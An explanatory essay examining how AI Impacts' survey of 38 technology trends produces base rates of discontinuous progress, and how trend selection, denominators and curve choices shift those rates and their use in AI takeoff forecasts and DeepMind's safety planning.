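# How the choice of technology trends determines estimates of how often large jumps occur

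## What a rate of technological jumps measures

A technological discontinuity, or jump, is a sudden advance in some measure of a technology, far beyond what earlier progress suggested. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the example of the first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919. Ocean liners had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years, and the plane crossed at around four times their record speed. Several researchers have tried to estimate how unusual such jumps are by counting them and dividing by a number of trends, years or technologies. There is no agreed list of technology trends, so each researcher has had to compile one, and the resulting rate depends heavily on how they chose the trends.

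### Why people want the rate

Most of the interest in how often technologies jump comes from a dispute about artificial intelligence (AI). Some people expect AI to improve quickly but steadily up to and past human ability, and others expect it to jump suddenly. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, started its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of historical cases, to inform that dispute. The group wanted to use the frequency of jumps in other technologies as a baseline for AI, which it could then revise using evidence about AI itself.

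If advanced AI comes with a large jump, AI Impacts argues, it is more likely to bring large shifts in power, to arrive sooner than forecasters predicted and to be dangerous. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* adds that one party could arguably not gain a decisive advantage over everybody else without a large jump of some kind. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across the whole range of intellectual work.)

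The answer also bears on how much time people would have to react. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes a gradual path on which AI takes years to go from human level to far beyond it, long enough to observe the changes, develop safety measures and adapt governance. On a rapid path, AI systems that automate AI research could make years of progress in months or weeks. Even the gradual path is fast by ordinary standards. The review uses AI researcher Paul Christiano's definition, under which the transition is slow if the economy doubles its output over four years before it first doubles in one year. The dispute is still open. *The five most important debates in AI right now* (Lee and Thompson, 2026) includes the question of whether AI will start improving itself without human help in 2027.

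A feedback loop of self-improvement, in which each advance speeds up the next, would strictly speaking contain no jump, as AI Impacts points out, because each step is only a little faster than the one before. It might still look like a jump to anybody living through it. A historical rate of jumps is therefore good evidence about sudden progress that comes from a single advance, and weaker evidence about progress that compounds.

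Where it applies, the base rate of jumps can strongly affect a forecast. AI Impacts reviewed eleven arguments that AGI would come with a jump and found none strong enough to raise its expectations above what it called the "extremely low base rate for all technologies". Several of its replies rely on that base rate. One argument is that intelligence may be simple, so a single discovery could deliver most of it. The group answered that people have invented many simple things before and jumps have stayed rare. Another argument is that the first machine able to replace a human at a task will already be far better than humans at parts of it. The group answered that one kind of system replaces another quite often without many jumps. Both replies would be weaker if jumps turned out to be common.

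Some people reject the baseline as a starting point because they think the way a technology works determines how large its first effects are, which makes the history of ships and buildings almost irrelevant. A physicist in 1945 could learn far more about the power of a fission bomb from nuclear physics than from the history of gunpowder. Defenders of the baseline reply that a regularity across many different fields probably has a common cause, even if nobody knows what it is, and that people should presume it holds for AI until they find a reason to think otherwise. This reply works only if the regularity is real, and establishing that requires measuring jumps consistently.

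### Measuring a jump in years

Every jump is a jump in some metric, a quantity that measures one aspect of a technology, such as the height of the tallest building. A trend is the record of one metric over time. One technology can have many metrics. For the cotton gin, a machine that removes the seeds from cotton, AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* lists cotton ginned per minute in perfect laboratory conditions, cotton ginned per worker per day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton, the number of injuries to workers, and several more. Even these metrics are not fully specified, since they don't include, for example, where the figures come from.

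Whether an invention made a jump can depend on the metric. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, laid in 1858, was an enormous jump in the speed of short messages, carrying 98 words in 16 hours when the fastest ships needed more than a week. For messages longer than about 1,400 words, Grace notes, a ship would still have been faster, so the cable was perhaps no progress for long messages.

An event is one development in the world, such as the laying of that cable. One event can produce more than one jump. The 1919 flight, for example, produced a jump in the speed of passenger travel across the Atlantic and another in the speed at which an army could deliver a payload across it.

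To give a jump a size, AI Impacts asks how long the old trend would have needed to produce the same progress. In AI Impacts' own example, the last recorded point stands at 600 units, progress has been running at 2 units a year, and five years later a new development reaches 800. The new point is 200 units above the last one. At 2 units a year, 200 units is 100 years of progress. Five years really did pass, so the development came 95 years early, and the group records a 95-year discontinuity. As a formula:

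size of the jump in years = (new value − last value) ÷ past progress per year − years since the last value

Measuring jumps in years lets researchers compare bridges with explosives, whose units have nothing in common, but it also makes the result very sensitive to the past rate of progress. If the trend had been 20 units a year, the same 200 units would have equaled ten years of progress, and the development would have been only five years early. Where progress had been close to zero, a modest gain can count as centuries of progress. When a metric rises above zero for the first time, the jump is infinite. AI Impacts treats such cases separately because they can be uninformative, as when the number of scooters of a given brand goes from zero to one on the first day of production.

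Researchers therefore have to decide what the past rate was. AI Impacts' researchers used their judgement and reconsidered the rate at each data point. They assumed linear or exponential growth unless the data clearly followed another curve, and favoured exponential growth when unsure. They used the average pace between two chosen points rather than fitting a line to all of them. They could also choose a late starting date. For example, if a metric was flat from 1900 to 1967 and then rose, they might compare a point from 1992 with the pace since 1967. After two jumps in a row, they generally treated the faster pace as the new trend.

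The size of a jump also depends on the shape of the trend curve. In the example above, exponential growth of a third of one per cent a year (which is also 2 units a year at a level of 600) would take about 86 years to reach 800. The jump would then be 81 years, compared with 95 for the straight line. The difference can be far larger in real cases. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of 1858, seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and Grace puts it around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of warships. But the growth of warships had been closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date. The ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve, depending on the measure of size.

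AI Impacts records a discontinuity when a development is at least ten years ahead of the past trend, and calls it large when it is at least a hundred years ahead. The 95-year example falls just short of the threshold for a large one. Both thresholds are conventions, and the counts depend on where they are set.

A researcher then judged whether each discontinuity was robust, meaning a clear departure from a well-formed past trend. This step is necessary because the formula gives a number even when the earlier data are too sparse or noisy to support one. For example, the series for book production in Western Europe is somewhat bumpy and has one data point every fifty or hundred years, so a point a hundred years ahead of the best guess would not be surprising. A large jump is therefore not necessarily robust, though even a fairly small jump can be robust if it clearly departs from a well-formed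 trend.

### What the count is divided by

A count of jumps shows how common they are only when it is divided by a denominator, such as the number of trends, data points, technologies, units of progress, or trend-years (one trend-year is one year of observation of one trend). The choice of denominator should follow from the population, the full set of trends or technologies that the researcher wants the rate to describe. The researcher takes cases from a sampling frame, a list meant to cover that population. Statistics Canada's guidance *Coverage and frames* lists the usual faults of a frame, which are missing members of the population, entries from outside it, misclassified members, and duplicates.

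Aviation accident rates work well because their denominator, the number of flights, is easy to define. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, put the number of flights in 2025 at 38.7 million, and its *Safety Report* (2026) counted 51 accidents, or 1.32 per million flights. *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*, from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, gives 85 accidents on about 38 million flights, or 2.2 per million departures. The accident counts differ widely, but the flight counts are close because each flight has a beginning and an end, airlines schedule it, and commercial databases keep the schedules. A dispute about the accident rate can therefore focus on what counts as an accident.

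Nobody has made the equivalent list for technology trends. AI Impacts wrote of a base rate for all technologies. But according to its methodology, the group deliberately looked for trends likely to jump and was not assessing how often jumps occur within a well-specified class of metrics, which would have been hard because good data are so rare.

It isn't clear that more effort would produce a complete list of technology trends, because trends don't come in separate units the way flights do. Grace observes that anybody can define arbitrarily many trends similar to a given one. She therefore finds the absolute number of events more interesting than the absolute number of jumps, and thinks the number of jumps means more as a fraction of the trends considered. Statisticians who lack a list sometimes divide a map of a country into plots that don't overlap and sample those. Technology trends are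 harder to divide this way because they can overlap almost completely, as cotton ginned per day and cotton ginned per worker per day do.

Some metrics also jump for reasons of no interest. AI Impacts mentions the number of live fish in Times Square, and weekly seltzer deliveries to one researcher's street around the time her household found a cheap supplier. The group excludes such metrics and limits its claim about rarity to "natural and desirable metrics". That is sensible, but deciding which metrics qualify takes judgement in borderline cases. Two careful people could agree to exclude the fish and still disagree about whether to include the greatest altitude reached by a man-made object, a record broken in 1918 by the German army's Paris Gun, which was built to shell a distant city.

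### How the rate can move while history stays the same

In a hypothetical history of ten trends, each a hundred years long, two trends contain one jump each and the other eight run smoothly, so 20 per cent of trends have a jump. A researcher can change that figure without altering any fact about the past by picking different trends, dividing by something other than the number of trends, or splitting the metrics more or less finely.

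Suppose two of ten trends have a jump, and a researcher has heard of both because people remember jumps and talk about them. The researcher studies those two and adds three smooth trends for comparison, so 40 per cent of the sample has a jump. Drawing five trends at random from the ten would give 20 per cent on average, though any single draw could differ a lot from that.

Dividing the number of jumps by the number of trend-years gives two jumps per thousand trend-years, or 0.2 per cent a year. This is compatible with the 20 per cent figure, which is the chance that a trend from this history jumps at some point in its century. The chance of a jump in any given decade is about 2 per cent, so 20 per cent is about ten times too high as a starting estimate for the next ten years of AI.

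The rate depends on how finely the researcher divides technologies into metrics, even if the researcher examines everything. Suppose two of ten trends have a jump, and one of those two is cotton ginned per day. If the researcher replaces it with five related metrics (output per worker, cost per pound and so on), all of which jump because of the same machine, six of the fourteen trends now have a jump and the rate is 43 per cent. If the researcher splits one of the smooth trends into five instead, the rate drops to two in fourteen, or 14 per cent. Splitting every trend into five metrics that each behave like the original would leave the rate at 20 per cent, but no rule defines an equal split of bridges and cotton gins.

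Narrower metrics can also contain jumps that broader ones lack. AI Impacts expects miles travelled per dollar to be more discontinuous for one brand of scooter than for scooters generally, and more discontinuous for scooters than for all transport. A new model can greatly change the figures for its own brand while hardly changing the overall cost of travel.

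## How AI Impacts chose its 38 trends

AI Impacts examined 38 technology trends and found a large robust discontinuity, meaning a clear jump equal to at least a century of progress, in 12 of them, or 32 per cent. The researchers chose the trends by asking people for examples of sudden progress and following up the promising ones, rather than by drawing from a list of technologies. The 32 per cent is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of all technology trends that jump.

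### From ninety suggestions to 38 trends

By December 2019 AI Impacts had collected about ninety suggestions. Many were answers to a question on Facebook and another on Quora. Others came from private conversations and from a bounty the group had offered on its site for discontinuous technologies. The researchers also searched Google Images for abrupt graphs and noted their subjects, and they found more candidates while studying earlier ones. One person might suggest a trend, such as building heights, and another a single achievement, such as the Burj Khalifa skyscraper in Dubai.

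These sources favour jumps to different degrees. The bounty was for discontinuous technologies, so nobody had a reason to submit a smooth trend. The image search favours jumps most, because the researcher sees the jump in the graph before adding the trend to the list.

About fifty of the suggestions never became finished case studies. The researchers had not looked into some and had begun others without finishing them, and many dropped out because nobody could find relevant data. AI Impacts does not explain how the other forty or so became 21 case studies, though some probably belonged to the same area, as building heights and the Burj Khalifa do. The 32 per cent therefore doesn't describe even the ninety suggestions. The fifty left over probably contain fewer jumps if the researchers took up the most promising suggestions first, but they could contain just as many jumps as the rest, proportionally,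 if missing data was the main obstacle.

For each suggestion they took up, the researchers then looked for metrics. AI Impacts illustrates this with an imaginary tip that fishing hooks became radically stronger in 1997. The researchers might look for data on the strength of hooks, annual spending on hooks, and how many fish a single hook could catch, since stronger hooks might affect all of these. They preferred metrics that seemed likely to contain a jump and metrics with data that were easy to collect. They therefore selected for jumps twice, first when choosing areas and again when choosing metrics.

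The researchers also sometimes included a suspected jump despite having very little data, as long as they could judge whether that development had been a jump. For example, they had no long record of the world's largest ships, but they had one for the largest ships of the Royal Navy. Three years before the *Great Eastern*, the biggest ship in the world was only about 4 per cent larger than the navy's biggest. The world record therefore could not have been rising much faster than the navy's, so the researchers could estimate how far ahead of its time the *Great Eastern* was.

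Some steps held down the share of trends with jumps. The researchers avoided metrics very close to ones they already knew had jumped, such as explosive power per gram divided by the number of people needed to set off the bomb. Grace says they also studied syphilis because they thought penicillin might have caused a jump in something. They checked deaths, cases, the effectiveness of treatment and the overall cost of treatment to the patient, and found no jump in any of them. A search like this adds several trends without jumps to the denominator.

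AI Impacts warns that, on balance, its selection of cases is probably "heavily skewed" towards large discontinuities. It says it aimed to find out roughly how easy large discontinuities are to find and in what situations they arise. The survey is well suited to that aim, because a researcher who wants to know whether century-sized jumps happen at all, or what they have in common, should look where they are likely to be.

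### What the 32 per cent is a share of

The survey contains several shares, depending on how large and how clear a jump has to be:

| Kind of discontinuity | Trends with at least one | Share of the 38 trends |
|---|---|---|
| Any (ten years or more) | 20 | 53% |
| Robust | 16 | 42% |
| Large (a hundred years or more) | 15 | 39% |
| Large and robust | 12 | 32% |

The clearest account of where these shares sit in the whole process comes from a discussion under Nuño Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a blog post in which Sempere made his own survey of fifty technologies. One of the AI Impacts researchers commented there that the group's selection had worked like a filter with five stages:

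1. all technologies
2. the technologies that somebody brought to the group's attention as possibly discontinuous
3. the ones that still looked worth a closer investigation after some cursory research
4. the ones with more than ten years of unexpected progress, once the researchers had found data and done the calculation
5. the ones with jumps that were particularly large and did not depend much on the method of calculation

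The 32 per cent, the commenter explained, is the share of the third stage that reached the fifth. By the same logic, the 53 per cent is the share of the third stage that reached the fourth. Neither figure covers the first two steps, from all technologies to the suggestions and from the suggestions to the serious candidates, and a base rate for all technologies has to start from the first stage. (The filter is also a simplification, since its stages consist of technologies and the 32 per cent is a share of trends.)

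The first two steps can matter far more than the last two. Suppose there were 1,000 technology trends, including the 38 in the survey. If none of the other 962 had a large robust jump, the overall share would be 12 in 1,000, or 1.2 per cent. If the other 962 had them as often as the 38, the share would be 32 per cent. The survey is consistent with either figure, though the 1.2 per cent depends on the invented total of 1,000.

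Errors in the survey itself seem small by comparison. Grace had corrected enough mistakes in the data to be sure that more remained, but would have been surprised if further work added or removed more than three of the ten events that caused large robust jumps.

### Whether the figure is an upper bound

AI Impacts suggests treating its results as "a loose upper bound" on how often similar trends jump. If researchers look where they expect jumps and find large, robust ones in 32 per cent of trends, then trends that nobody suspected should jump less often.

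The mix of trends gives this some support. Sixteen of the 38 measure what AI Impacts calls a product feature, a desirable characteristic of a usable thing that is far from being its whole purpose, such as the size of a ship. Thirteen of those 16 (81 per cent) had a discontinuity of some kind, compared with seven of the other 22 (32 per cent). Grace counts the large number of product features as some evidence that the group had managed to steer towards jumpy trends. She also suggests that product features may be common in the survey because they are relatively easy to measure, which draws researchers to them and also lets researchers find the jumps in them.

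If only one trend in ten measured a product feature, and product-feature trends and other trends each kept their rates from the survey, 37 per cent of trends would have a discontinuity instead of 53 per cent. Nobody knows what proportion of trends should measure product features.

The 32 per cent figure might also be too low, partly because AI Impacts examined some trends for only a limited period and would have missed any jumps outside it. For image recognition, the researchers compared AlexNet, a neural network that won a well-known competition in 2012, with just two years of earlier competition results. Grace mentions seven trends for which the group mostly checked whether a single development had been a jump, usually because data were too hard to find. None of the seven had a discontinuity, and excluding them would raise the share of trends with a large robust jump to 12 out of 31, or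 39 per cent.

The rules for counting jumps also tend to lower the count. AI Impacts did not consider a data point as a possible jump if it had fewer than two earlier points to compare it with, or if the researchers expected that earlier data were missing, so a jump early in a trend's history could easily go uncounted. The robustness requirement excluded other apparent jumps, such as two cotton gins from 1747 and 1788 that appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of their trend, because AI Impacts suspected that it didn't know about the machines that came before them. Sempere thinks this requirement excludes too many jumps that probably happened but left poor data, such as the fall in book prices after the printing press reached Europe.

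The bound also assumes that the researchers were good at guessing where jumps would be, and Grace came to doubt this. She reports that they found many discontinuities where they weren't necessarily looking, and that their deliberate efforts to find them "just weren't very effective". Some of the best-known inventions on the list were disappointing. Eli Whitney's cotton gin was probably a moderate jump in a noisy trend, and breech-loading rifles made no apparent difference to how fast guns could fire, because other guns were already about as fast. The main span of the George Washington Bridge, which opened in 1931, was a large robust jump, but Grace isn't sure what made it so long.

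If the guesses were no better than chance, 32 per cent is an estimate of the true share, which could be higher or lower. Even a random sample of 38 trends, 12 of them with jumps, would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 19 to 47 per cent.

However, the unexpected jumps are weaker evidence than they may appear, because the researchers found them in trends they already had some reason to examine. Suppose somebody suggests the Burj Khalifa as a jump in building heights, and the researchers then discover that an Egyptian pyramid made a much larger one. The pyramid is a surprise, but the researchers were looking at building heights because somebody already suspected a jump there. If some trends are generally jumpier than others, a suspicion about one event will tend to lead researchers to trends that contain other jumps.

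The survey's figures suggest that this happens with ordinary discontinuities. If every trend had the same chance of jumping, and one jump did not make another more likely, about a third of the trends with a discontinuity would have more than one. The actual figure was 14 out of 20. This may be partly because some trends have longer records, which leave more room for jumps. Of the 12 trends with large robust discontinuities, only two had more than one, which is about what chance would produce.

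The 32 per cent figure is not a strict upper bound, but as an estimate for trends in general it is more likely to be too high than too low. The researchers were trying to find jumps, and their selection would have lowered the figure only if they were worse than chance at finding them. Grace's impression was that the inventions people regard as a big deal are only loosely connected to the ones that made jumps.

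### Correcting for the selection

How far the true share lies below 32 per cent depends on how strongly the selection favoured jumps. Let p be the share of all trends that contain a large robust jump, and suppose that a trend with such a jump was k times as likely to end up in the survey as a trend without one. This number k is the selection factor. The trends with and without a jump then appear in the survey in the ratio kp to 1 − p, so the share with a jump that researchers observe, s, is

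s = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

Solving this for p gives the true share:

p = s / (s + k(1 − s))

The value of s is 0.32 for large robust jumps and 0.53 for jumps of any kind. The true shares for a few values of k are as follows.

| Selection factor k | Trends with a large robust jump | Trends with any discontinuity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48% | 69% |
| 1 | 32% | 53% |
| 2 | 19% | 36% |
| 5 | 9% | 18% |
| 20 | 2% | 5% |

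To illustrate the row for k = 5, suppose that 86 of 1,000 trends contain a large robust jump. If researchers examine half of those 86 and a tenth of the other 914, their survey will include 43 trends with a jump and about 91 without. Trends with a jump will then make up 32 per cent of the survey, but they make up only a little under 9 per cent of all 1,000 trends.

A selection factor of 20 is less extreme than it may sound, because the factors at each step of the selection multiply. Suppose that people were twice as likely to suggest a trend with a jump as one without, and that the researchers were twice as likely to take it up and twice as likely to finish it. The overall factor would be 8 and the true share about 6 per cent. A step can also lower k. For example, if jumps tend to occur in periods with poor records, the need for data would have removed some of them.

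The two columns can also have different values of k. People probably remember a jump of several centuries better than one of 15 years, so the selection factor is probably higher for large jumps.

Nobody has measured k. That would require examining trends drawn at random and comparing the share that jumped with the share in the survey. Grace lists what a more random sample would look like among the questions she would still like to answer. A smaller test would be to finish investigating a random handful of the fifty suggestions that AI Impacts set aside. This would show whether the researchers had picked the trends most prone to jumps from the ninety suggestions, but not how the ninety differ from trends that nobody suggested. Without such a test, the survey is compatible with a true share of 2 per cent and with one of 32 per cent, so any single figure depends on an assumption about k.

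### Opposite readings of the same search

Researchers have drawn opposite lessons from the effort that went into this survey. Grace concluded in April 2020 that discontinuities, and large ones in particular, were more common than she had previously thought, "though still not that common". She had earlier taken the difficulty of finding good cases as a sign that there were few of them, since few promising suggestions came in and those often turned out to be smooth. She gave that difficulty less weight once better suggestions arrived and jumps turned up in unexpected places. A more mundane reason was that the group's more systematic methods now flagged many jumps that don't look remarkable on a graph, and she was less sure how much those mattered.

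Researchers at Google DeepMind later used the survey to argue that jumps are rare. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how they hope to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. One of their five core assumptions is that general AI capabilities will not make large jumps as long as computing power, research effort and data increase gradually. This assumption lets them test safety methods on each generation of AI systems and plan for the next few, without preparing for arbitrarily capable systems that could appear at any time.

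Shah and colleagues first support the assumption by arguing that large jumps are rare wherever many people are working hard to improve something. Research in such a field splits into many streams, each addressing part of the problem. If all the parts have to work together, a breakthrough in one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If the parts can replace each other, overall progress is the sum of many contributions, whose ups and downs partly cancel out. Shah and colleagues then check this reasoning against history. They acknowledge that AI Impacts documented several events worth more than a century of progress, but add that, given the group's "extensive search for examples", Grace concluded that the base rate for a jump in AI is relatively low.

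This amounts to dividing the number of jumps by everything the group searched. Dividing by the 38 trends it examined gives 32 per cent, which few people would call rare. To get a low rate, one has to include all the technologies that the researchers and the people who sent them suggestions considered and passed over. Nobody has counted those, and it isn't clear how many there were, since somebody who answers a question on Facebook names the examples that come to mind and does not search the history of technology for more. The argument also assumes that if people search hard for jumps and find only a few, there must be few to find, an inference that Grace had come to trust less.

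The conclusion that Shah and colleagues attribute to Grace comes from the AI Impacts page on the likelihood of a jump around AGI, which their reference list cites, and not from her April 2020 post. The page dates from February 2018 and was last updated on 26 May 2020. On it, AI Impacts called the base rate for all technologies extremely low. The group wrote that it had verified around five examples of discontinuities larger than about ten years, knew of several other likely cases, and had not completed the investigation. The examples it had documented were nuclear weapons, high-temperature superconductors, rocket cars and somewhat faster aeroplanes.

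By April 2020 AI Impacts had linked discontinuities of ten years or more to 63 events. The May update to the page kept the sentence about five examples, and the page does not give the number of cases they were drawn from. Shah and colleagues therefore took their count of large jumps from the finished survey but based their judgement that jumps are rare on a page that describes the survey as unfinished.

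Their conclusion could still be right for the kind of progress they have in mind, which is narrower than technology trends in general. Six of the 38 trends measure something close to how well a product does its job, such as the amount of cotton one person can gin in a day, and none of the six had a large discontinuity. Three more were meant to measure the overall value of an activity, taking its costs into account. Grace found no discontinuities in those, though she warns that they were particularly hard to measure. If general AI capability resembles these trends more than it resembles the size of ships, a low base rate is reasonable. But nine trends is a very small sample, and several had poor data.

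Shah and colleagues also define a jump differently, as progress that is sudden relative to the computing power and effort that people put in. AI Impacts measured progress against time. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the earlier trend in explosive power for a given weight, but the Manhattan Project, which produced them, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably a sharp increase over earlier spending on explosives research. Part of that jump might disappear if somebody plotted explosive power against spending. AI Impacts did not make that comparison for its 38 trends, so its survey does not give a rate of jumps relative to inputs.

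Shah and colleagues also use the presumed rarity of jumps to answer the argument against their assumption that they find most compelling, which is that AI might cross a threshold beyond which it can suddenly do much more. They reply that other fields have thresholds too and jumps are still rare, so crossing one will probably have little effect. Yet at least two of the ten events behind large robust jumps seem to have involved such a threshold. Grace explains that aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but their speed could not count towards the transatlantic record until they could fly the 1,600 miles or so across the ocean without stopping, and by then they were far faster than ships. The intercontinental missile of 1957 had even less room for a gradual start, because a missile that coasts for most of its flight needs a speed of roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at all. The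 first one to do so was therefore bound to be far faster than any plane.

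## The same jumps divided by trends, years, data points and progress

The 12 trends with a large robust jump contain 14 such jumps, since two of the trends have two each. AI Impacts divided these 14 jumps, which came from only ten events, by trends, years, data points and progress. The results look very different but don't conflict, because each measures the frequency of jumps relative to a different quantity.

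| Denominator | All trends | Only trends with such a jump | Question the rate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trends | 0.37 per trend | 1.2 per trend | How many large robust jumps does the recorded history of a trend contain? |
| Years | 0.1% | 0.2% | How likely is such a jump in a given year of a trend? |
| Data points | 1.4% | 4.9% | How likely is a new data point to be such a jump? |
| Progress | 14% | 38% | How likely is it that a trend passed a given level in such a jump? |

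Selecting jumpy trends probably inflates all of these rates, just as it inflates the 32 per cent. The rates in the third column are also of little use for forecasting, because nobody knows beforehand which trends will jump.

The rate per trend is not adjusted for the length of each trend's record. The image recognition data run from 2010 to 2012, while the record of the tallest structures starts around 10,000 BC, yet each counts as one trend. The figure of 0.37 is therefore the expected number of jumps per trend over an unspecified length of time.

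AI forecasts depend heavily on whether large jumps are divided by years or by progress. At 0.1 per cent a year, a given AI metric has about a 1 per cent chance of a large robust jump in the next ten years. But Grace also interprets the 14 per cent as the chance that a given level of progress arrives in a large robust jump. That makes 14 per cent the starting estimate for whether AI will pass human level in such a jump. This figure is higher because large jumps are rare but each accounts for a lot of progress. Using it for human level assumes that human level is as likely to fall inside a jump as any other level.

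### How the records affect the shares of progress and of data points

A jump's share of progress depends on what happens after it. In the survey's data, a short message crossed the Atlantic at about 14 knots by the fastest ship, at an average of about 455 knots by the first telegraph cable in 1858, and at about 35,000 knots by the second in 1866. The first cable accounted for 97 per cent of all progress up to 1858 but only about 1 per cent of progress up to 1866, and Grace notes that its jump is almost invisible on a graph that includes the second cable. The second cable was also a large robust jump, so jumps still accounted for most of the trend's progress. If the improvement after 1858 had come gradually, their share would have fallen to about 1 per cent, even though the 1858 jump would have been just as large.

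A logarithmic scale, which counts each doubling as the same amount of progress, reduces this effect. On that scale the first cable's share falls from 68 per cent to 37 per cent. Across the whole survey the choice of scale makes little difference. Large robust jumps account for 14 per cent of progress on an ordinary scale and 16 per cent on a logarithmic scale. Both figures are averages of each trend's share, because progress measured in different units, such as knots and metres, cannot be added together.

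The rate per data point depends on how many records the researchers collected. The book production series has one point every fifty or hundred years, while the airspeed series has about sixty points between 1903 and 1956. A new data point can therefore represent a century of work or less than a year.

For *Historic trends in altitude* (2020), AI Impacts deliberately left the data less complete where filling the gaps would have taken a lot of work and seemed unlikely to affect the conclusions about jumps. This is a sensible way to look for jumps, but nearly all the omitted records are ordinary ones, so leaving them out raises the share of data points that are jumps.

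It is also unclear whether the denominator includes the points that AI Impacts ruled out as possible jumps, such as the first two in each trend. If a trend has ten points and one jump, the rate is 10 per cent if all the points are counted, but 12.5 per cent if only the eight that could have been jumps are.

Even so, a rate per step may suit Shah and colleagues' plans better than a rate per year, because they need to know how likely the next generation of AI systems is to bring a surprise. They can accept some sudden improvements, as long as these are not too large, too frequent or too general. But the 1.4 per cent rate doesn't transfer directly to their case, because a new record for bridge spans is not much like a new generation of AI models.

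### Why the survey has two yearly rates

Besides the 0.1 per cent, AI Impacts gives a second yearly rate of around 0.02 per cent, which covers all the years of every metric. The 0.1 per cent is an average of rates: the researchers worked out the rate for each trend and then averaged the results, leaving out trends for which this made little sense, such as those where they had looked at only one development. The 0.02 per cent is a pooled rate, meaning the total number of jumps divided by the total number of years. If trend i has Jᵢ jumps in Tᵢ years, and there are n trends, then

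average of rates = (J₁/T₁ + J₂/T₂ + … + Jₙ/Tₙ) / n

pooled rate = (J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₙ) / (T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ)

If one trend has one jump in 100 years and another has none in 10,000 years, their yearly rates are 1 per cent and zero, which average 0.5 per cent. Pooling the years gives one jump in 10,100 years, or roughly 0.01 per cent, about fifty times lower. The average is the chance of hitting the jump when picking one of the two trends at random and then a random year from it. The pooled rate is the chance when picking at random from all 10,100 years, almost all of which belong to the long trend.

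The survey's altitude trend is much longer than 10,000 years. It begins with thrown rocks, since chimpanzees throw stones and early humans presumably did too. A good throw reaches about 25 metres, and the survey's data place the first one around 350,000 BC. The 20 trends with at least one jump add up to roughly 400,000 trend-years, and altitude makes up nearly nine tenths of them. Another 18 of these trends are mostly short and add little.

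AI Impacts does not state which jumps its 0.02 per cent counts, but it probably includes all 88 discontinuities of ten years or more. Dividing those by 400,000 trend-years gives 0.02 per cent, while dividing the 14 large robust ones gives only about 0.003 per cent. The two published yearly rates therefore probably count different jumps. If so, pooling lowers the rate of large robust jumps from 0.1 per cent to 0.003 per cent, or about thirtyfold rather than fivefold. However, if AI Impacts had left out the altitude trend, the 13 other large robust jumps would also give about 0.02 per cent, although the group describes the figure as covering every metric it considered.

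The pooled rate depends mostly on how far back the altitude trend goes, whichever jumps are counted. Without that trend, the rate for discontinuities of all sizes would be about 0.15 per cent instead of 0.02 per cent. The researchers did not search most of the years that trend covers for jumps. They started in 1783, when a series of balloon records began, because earlier records are hard or impossible to find. They collected a few older heights only to get a rough trend.

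One of these older heights comes from 1280, when an explosion in a building full of gunpowder threw debris perhaps 2.5 kilometres into the air. That could have been an enormous jump, but kites may have reached one or two kilometres long before, and nobody can now tell whether it was. The pooled rate includes all these early years as years without a jump. Altitude has one large robust jump in the about 240 years since 1783, or 0.4 per cent a year. If the count starts in 350,000 BC, the rate falls to 0.0003 per cent a year.

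The average of rates has the opposite weakness, in that short trends can dominate it. The trend for the warmest superconductor (a material that conducts electricity without resistance) covers about a century and contains one large robust jump, so its rate is about 1 per cent a year. Judging by the dates of the other trends, roughly half of the survey's 0.1 per cent comes from this one material, discovered in 1987.

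Short trends without a jump also make the average rate less reliable. The record of the best chess programs covers 34 years and has no jump, so it counts as a rate of zero and has the same weight in the average as a thousand years of Atlantic crossings. But even if the true rate for chess programs were 0.1 per cent a year, there would be a 97 per cent chance of seeing no jump in 34 years.

If every trend had the same chance of jumping in every year, and the researchers had searched every year equally well, the two methods would estimate the same number. The pooled rate would then be the better estimate, because luck in the short trends would affect it less. The thirtyfold gap suggests that these conditions don't hold and that neither figure is a good estimate for a typical trend in a typical year.

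### How the mix of trends affects the rate

Every rate in the survey also depends on the kinds of trends the survey includes. AI Impacts sorted the 38 trends by what they measure. Some track technical features, which are basic physical quantities such as the intensity of a light source. Others track product performance, using measures close to the purpose of a product. The remaining trends include the number of books produced, deaths from syphilis and the price of books.

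| Type of trend | Trends | Jumps of any size | Per trend | Large jumps | Per trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 73 | 4.6 | 32 | 2.0 |
| Technical features | 8 | 8 | 1.0 | 3 | 0.4 |
| Product performance | 6 | 2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Others | 8 | 5 | 0.6 | 4 | 0.5 |
| All | 38 | 88 | 2.3 | 39 | 1.0 |

These counts include jumps that were not robust. Product features make up 42 per cent of the trends and 83 per cent of the jumps. The overall figure of 2.3 jumps per trend describes no type well, because it is half the rate for product features and more than twice the rate for any other type.

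The 22 trends that are not product features have 15 jumps, or 0.7 per trend. If all four types count equally, the rate is about 1.6 per trend, the average of 4.6, 1.0, 0.3 and 0.6. For large jumps, the rate is 1.0 per trend across all trends in the survey, 0.3 without product features and 0.7 with equal weights.

Weighting the four types equally is as much a choice as using the survey's own mix. It gives a quarter of the weight to "others", the group for whatever didn't fit elsewhere. Dividing technical features into physics and chemistry would create a fifth type and change the answer again.

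The rate for a population of trends is the average of the rates for each type, weighted by that type's share of the population. The survey provides estimates of the rates but not the shares. Different shares can give any figure from 0.3 to 4.6 jumps per trend, so the correct figure depends on which population one means. For the kinds of records that people like to set, such as the tallest, longest and largest of everything, product features should probably have most of the weight. For measures of how well a product does its job, product performance should have all the weight, which gives a rate of 0.3.

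Even with the population stated, the rates for each type are uncertain. None of the six performance trends has a large jump, but that is compatible with a true share of up to about 39 per cent. The rate for product features depends partly on how the researchers drew their curves. Nineteen of the 73 jumps are in the size of Royal Navy ships, measured in two ways, and all 19 disappear if the expected growth follows a hyperbola. That change alone would lower the rate for product features from 4.6 to 3.4.

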